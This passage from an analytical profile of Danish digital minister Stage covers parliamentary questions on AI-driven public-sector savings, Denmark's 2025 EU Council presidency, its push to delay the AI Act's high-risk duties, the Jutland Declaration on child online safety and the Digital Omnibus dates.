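Stage faced pressure from both sides over how much work AI could save in the public sector. Alexander Ryle of Liberal Alliance asked when the taskforce would present its target for freeing up staff time, which Politiken had reported was due by March 2025. She replied on 27 May that she expected it soon (*Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA) stillet den 29. april 2025*, 2025).

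Bech-Nielsen feared that the government would count the savings before they existed. She asked how it would ensure that it took the money only after an AI system was shown to work, and recalled the scandal over savings plans at the tax administration some years earlier.

Dansk Industri, the employers' organisation, argued that AI could help pay for higher defence spending. It estimated that AI could free up at least 22,000 full-time positions in the public sector by 2030 and 55,000 by 2035. Bech-Nielsen asked Stage to confirm that such estimates left out the costs of introducing and running the systems. Stage declined to go into detail because her ministry had not helped to produce them. In another answer, she said only that several conditions had to be in place before authorities could achieve the gains they wanted.

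In her answer of 27 May, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 30. april 2025* (2025), Stage said that responsible use of AI meant systems that worked, improved quality and made authorities more efficient. For the timing of the savings, she referred Bech-Nielsen to a separate answer from the same day, in which she cited the government's agreement with the municipalities and regions on funding the taskforce. The agreement also committed them to free up the gains "as far as possible". Stage did not promise in either answer that proof would come before budget cuts.

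In June the taskforce published its target of freeing at least 50 million working hours, or 30,000 full-time positions. Bech-Nielsen then asked whether the government planned to budget for savings before it had reached the target or shown that it was possible. Stage replied on 12 August without answering yes or no. She wrote that the freed resources should go where they created most value, sometimes to relieve staff shortages, sometimes to raise quality and in some cases to support a reallocation of resources.

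## What did she do during Denmark's 2025 EU presidency?

Denmark held the Council presidency from 1 July to 31 December 2025, after Poland and before Cyprus (Balázs, 2025, *Priority dossiers under the Danish EU Council Presidency*). Ministers from the 27 member states negotiate EU laws in the Council, meeting in different groups for different subjects. Stage's group was the telecommunications one, where the digital ministers meet.

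### What the chair could and could not do

The chair decides which questions the ministers discuss, sends out papers to guide the debate and looks for compromises when governments disagree. Danish officials did the same in the working groups where civil servants negotiate the details. Once the Council has a position on a law, the presidency also negotiates with the European Parliament on the Council's behalf.

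But the chair cannot pass laws alone. With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose them, and most need the approval of both the Council and the Parliament. Other governments also expect the chair to broker agreements fairly instead of using the position to get its own way. Denmark tested that expectation when its government campaigned to delay the AI Act while its officials were asking the other countries whether they wanted a delay.

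### Two priorities

Stage set out her plans on 21 May 2025 in four written answers to Alexander Ryle, which the digital committee forwarded to the Folketing's EU committee five days later. She wrote that the presidency gave Denmark a rare chance to set the EU's agenda and that Europe's digital competitiveness would be one of her main priorities. She planned to bring EU ministers and the Commission together in December to discuss simpler digital rules. She also wanted the ministers to press the Commission to cut more red tape by adopting Council conclusions, a joint political statement without legal force.

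Her other priority was protecting children online. She called for mandatory age verification on all relevant digital services. She also planned a joint declaration by ministers to build support for strict protection in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission was not expected to propose until the second half of 2026. These goals were realistic because a chair can deliver a debate or a declaration within six months, but rarely a finished law.

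She named the same two priorities to the European Parliament's internal market committee on 15 July, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council determined to regulate minors' access*. She also supported postponing elements of the AI Act there to give companies, especially smaller ones, more time. When she appeared before the industry committee the next day, some members wanted Europe to depend less on foreign technology companies, and others asked how the EU's law on online platforms affected free speech and privacy (European Parliament's *Danish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities*).

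### Stopping the clock on the AI Act

The proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act became known as "stop the clock". Denmark argued for it because the standards were late. In *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, a 2025 paper on a Commission plan to get more companies and authorities to use AI, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote that the duties for high-risk AI systems should start later unless the standards were finished and approved in time. This would give companies the time to adapt that lawmakers had originally intended.

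In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The US government and American technology companies were also criticising the Act. In her interview with Euronews that month, Stage denied that her wish to review it had anything to do with the US position. She said Europe needed to simplify the rules "for our own sake, not for others", but accepted an indirect connection, because Europe had to keep up with the United States.

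Her denial is credible as far as her own motives go. In November 2024, before the Trump administration took office and began pressing the EU to soften its approach to technology companies, she had already argued that Europe was falling behind. That does not rule out American influence on the Commission or on other governments.

In September, the Commission still resisted pausing the AI Act. The week after Draghi called for a pause, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Kroet, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). In a discussion note of 23 September, the Danish presidency asked the other governments whether the delays could justify a pause, and they were divided (Agence Europe, *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*).

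Stage argued for a regulatory pause on 10 October. She told Agence Europe that companies did not have the standards and guidelines they needed, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" She said it was the politicians' own fault if they were not ready. Stieffatre reports in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported the possibility of a pause.

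Four days later, the Danish Government (2025) sent the Commission its proposals for the Digital Omnibus, the planned package to simplify EU digital laws. It asked for at least one more year before the high-risk duties applied, because the standards would be at least a year late and the Commission's own guidelines were also well behind schedule. It wanted other changes to the AI Act as well:

| Duty in the AI Act | Danish proposal |
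|---|---|
| Assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before using it | Remove the duty for companies and let public authorities monitor them instead |
| Register high-risk AI systems in an EU database | Abolish the duty or limit it to essential information |
| Prepare technical documentation before putting a high-risk AI system on the market | Let small companies and start-ups provide it only on request |
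| Make sure that staff know enough about AI | Replace the duty with non-binding guidance |
| Report any breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident | Remove these breaches from the definition |

The proposals covered much more than AI. The government estimated that complying with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and related Danish rules cost Danish companies close to two billion euros a year. It wanted the GDPR's requirements to depend more on actual risk. It also suggested that websites should not need cookie banners for technical functions and simple visitor statistics.

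Postponing the high-risk duties by a year fits Stage's position in May, when she rejected a moratorium on the Act but accepted a later date if the standards were not ready. By October it was clear that the standards would not be ready. The bans on unacceptable uses and the rules for general-purpose models would stay in force, and companies would know roughly what to prepare for.

The rest of the list is harder to reconcile with her argument for certainty. Dropping the advance assessment of fundamental rights would change what companies had to do, and she had warned that a moratorium would cause that kind of uncertainty. But she had said in May that she was open to changes where the Act overlapped with other laws, and the government justified this change by an overlap with the GDPR. It did not cite an overlap for the duty to train staff, which it considered unclear and costly.

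### The case against a delay

The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, had discussed the Act with regulators, campaign groups and several governments on 22 September. It warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause led countries to put off naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and their absence could then become another reason to wait. Even some governments that wanted to suspend the high-risk duties said any pause should be limited and targeted.

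Denmark had named its own authorities on time, so the criticism did not apply to Stage's work at home, though it could still apply to the effect of her campaign elsewhere. The Danish government thought a one-year extension would keep enough pressure on the standards bodies to finish. But it had asked for "at least" a year, which gave them less reason to hurry.

Stage replied that rules are pointless if companies cannot comply with them. Her argument is persuasive about the deadline but somewhat overstated, because a company can legally meet the requirements without official standards, although doing so is riskier. Her reply also leaves out the people the duties are meant to protect. If an AI system rejects someone's job application during the delay, duties that apply only afterwards do not help that person.

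The Commission had changed its position by November. On the 19th it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, and experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier (Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025)).

### The Jutland Declaration

Stage wanted more regulation on children's safety. On 9 and 10 October, she chaired an informal meeting of digital ministers in Horsens, Jutland, where age verification was a main topic. An official from the Danish Agency for Digital Government showed the ministers a system that lets users prove they are over a certain age, such as 15 or 18, without sharing any other personal information. The system was compatible with the Commission's design for such systems.

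The ministers then issued the declaration she had announced in May, *The Jutland Declaration* (Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2025). They called for mandatory age verification that is effective and protects privacy, on social media and other services that pose a significant risk to minors. They also wanted action on addictive features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and better regulation of some loot boxes, which are random rewards that players pay for in video games. They also said that responsibility should not shift to parents.

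Ministers from 25 EU countries, Norway and Iceland signed. Stage's ministry therefore announced the support of 27 European countries, which could easily be mistaken for all 27 EU members. Switzerland attended the meeting without signing. Belgium and Estonia were the only EU countries that did not sign. Belgium's federal minister, Vanessa Matz, had wanted to join but said that an objection from the region of Flanders prevented it, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium declines to sign EU declaration on online child protection*.

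The declaration does not require the governments that signed it to pass laws or platforms to change anything. The European Conservative's *EU Ministers Agree on Tighter Control Over the Internet*, which raised concerns that the declaration could lead to overreach, also described it as non-binding. The declaration's value was political, because it gave the Commission evidence that nearly every government wanted it to act.

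It did not set a minimum age either. The presidency's own account, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of discussions during the informal meeting of Telecommunications Ministers* (2025), reported that the vast majority of ministers wanted a legally binding minimum age for social media and that most wanted the same age across the EU. They suggested ages between 14 and 16. Agence Europe's *EU27 agree on principle of protecting minors online but not on method* described more disagreement, with suggestions from 12 to 16. The most critical countries raised young people's freedom of expression and access to information, as well as the role of parents, and doubted whether the EU had the legal power to impose a ban.

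Stage favoured a minimum age of 15 but was willing to let countries choose their own, even if the rules then varied across Europe. This was a concession, since she wanted simpler, more uniform rules for companies. She also wanted a new law, because guidelines could "change from one day to the next", and she did not consider this unnecessary regulation. Her aims of simplifying rules and protecting children are compatible if protecting children justifies the extra burden.

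### Denmark's own age limit

Denmark developed its own proposals without waiting for the EU. The Alliance for a Safe and Good Digital Childhood, which the government had set up in 2024, published 11 recommendations in September 2025, including clearer guidance for parents and tougher requirements for technology companies. The government published a white paper on children's digital lives in October, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). Frederiksen also proposed an age limit of 15 for social media that month.

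The SVM government reached a political agreement on the age limit for social media in November, under which parents would be able to let children use it from the age of 13. According to Digitaliseringsministeriet's official diary, Stage spoke to the press on 7 November about a deal on protecting children online. The agreement had still not become law when she left office in June 2026.

Egelund, her successor, sent a draft bill out for consultation on 7 September 2026. She had removed the exception for parents and planned to put the bill to the Folketing in early 2027 so that it could take effect on 1 July that year (B.T., *Regeringen sender lovforslag om aldersgrænse på sociale platforme i høring*, 2026). Frederik Waage, a law professor, objected that the draft overlooked young people's right to express themselves and might conflict with the Danish constitution (Bundgaard, *Juraprofessor*,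 2026).

Ten days after Egelund's draft, the Commission presented the EU KIDS Act, its own proposal on children and social media. Under the proposal, children under 13 could not have accounts, and those between 13 and 15 could only use limited accounts set up through their parents (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). These age limits are closer to those in the Danish agreement from Stage's time than to those in Egelund's stricter bill. The resemblance does not show that the Commission copied Denmark, because Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had announced an expert panel on the subject a month before the Horsens meeting, and countries such as Spain and France were pressing for limits of their own.

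The EU proposal then delayed the Danish one. The Commission announced that it would not approve new national limits on access to social media for 12 months, and B.T.'s *Minister vil udfordre EU-stop for dansk aldersgrænse på sociale platforme* (2026) reported on 2 November that Egelund would challenge the decision. She pointed out that 25 member states had used the Jutland Declaration a year earlier to call on the Commission to act. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Digital Services Act, thought the Danish limit might have to wait three years. Egelund did not say whether she still expected it to start in July 2027.

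### The December meeting

Stage did not attend the digital ministers' formal meeting in Brussels on 5 December 2025. Denmark's minister there was Torsten Schack Pedersen, who was responsible for preparedness and cybersecurity, according to the Council of the EU's *List of participants* (2025). Stage's official diary has no entry for that day, and neither document gives a reason for her absence.

The ministers unanimously adopted the conclusions on digital competitiveness that she had promised in May, according to *Verslag Telecomraad*, Karremans and van Marum's report to the Dutch parliament. She was absent that day but may still have helped shape the conclusions, because governments negotiate such texts before ministers meet.

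In the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the Digital Decade* (2025), ministers noted with concern that the EU was not on track to meet all its 2030 digital targets, particularly on AI use, the digitalisation of small companies and digital skills. They called for simple, predictable rules and systematic checks on whether existing digital laws harmed competitiveness or were hard to enforce. They promised to give the Commission's simplification proposals their "full attention".

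This met her aim of getting conclusions adopted, but they were less specific than she had wanted. She had hoped to use them to strengthen the balance between data protection and innovation, but they do not mention the GDPR. The ministers also did not call for a delay to the AI Act. They held her planned debate on simplification and welcomed the Digital Omnibus, but insisted that simplification should not lead to deregulation (Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025)).

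### From the Danish presidency to the new dates

The Commission's proposal on the AI Act reached the Council shortly before Denmark's presidency ended. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply. Without that decision, the duties would begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

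Denmark prioritised the delay over the rest of the AI proposal. In a note of 10 December, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), the presidency asked governments whether they agreed that more time was necessary, how much, and whether the dates should depend on the standards. National officials were to discuss this for the first time on 15 December, in a group that handled simplification across policies. The presidency said the answers would help Cyprus draft a compromise.

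Cyprus drafted the first compromise in January 2026 and secured the agreement on the law in May. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, nearly four weeks after Stage had left office, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* noted. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The lawmakers chose fixed dates, one of the options in the Danish note, instead of linking the start to a Commission decision:

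| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delays of sixteen and twelve months match Denmark's request for at least a year. But the new dates were already in the Commission's proposal, and Denmark was one of several countries asking for more time, alongside Draghi and dozens of large companies. The standards were also late regardless of what Stage said. Her campaign may have made it easier for the Commission to change its position between September and November, but no published account shows that it did.

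Her government's influence on the process is easier to establish. Under the Danish presidency, officials asked the other countries about a pause while the Commission was still ruling out a general moratorium. They then started work on the delay within a month of the Commission's proposal. That early start may have mattered, because the amendment took effect only six days before the old deadline, although Cyprus had to find the compromise.

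Denmark, Slovenia and Spain opposed plans raised in those negotiations to move some product laws to a part of the AI Act where fewer of its requirements apply directly. The three governments argued in *Simplification Without Deregulation* that this would reduce protection and create the legal uncertainty it was supposed to remove. The paper is not evidence of Stage's personal role.
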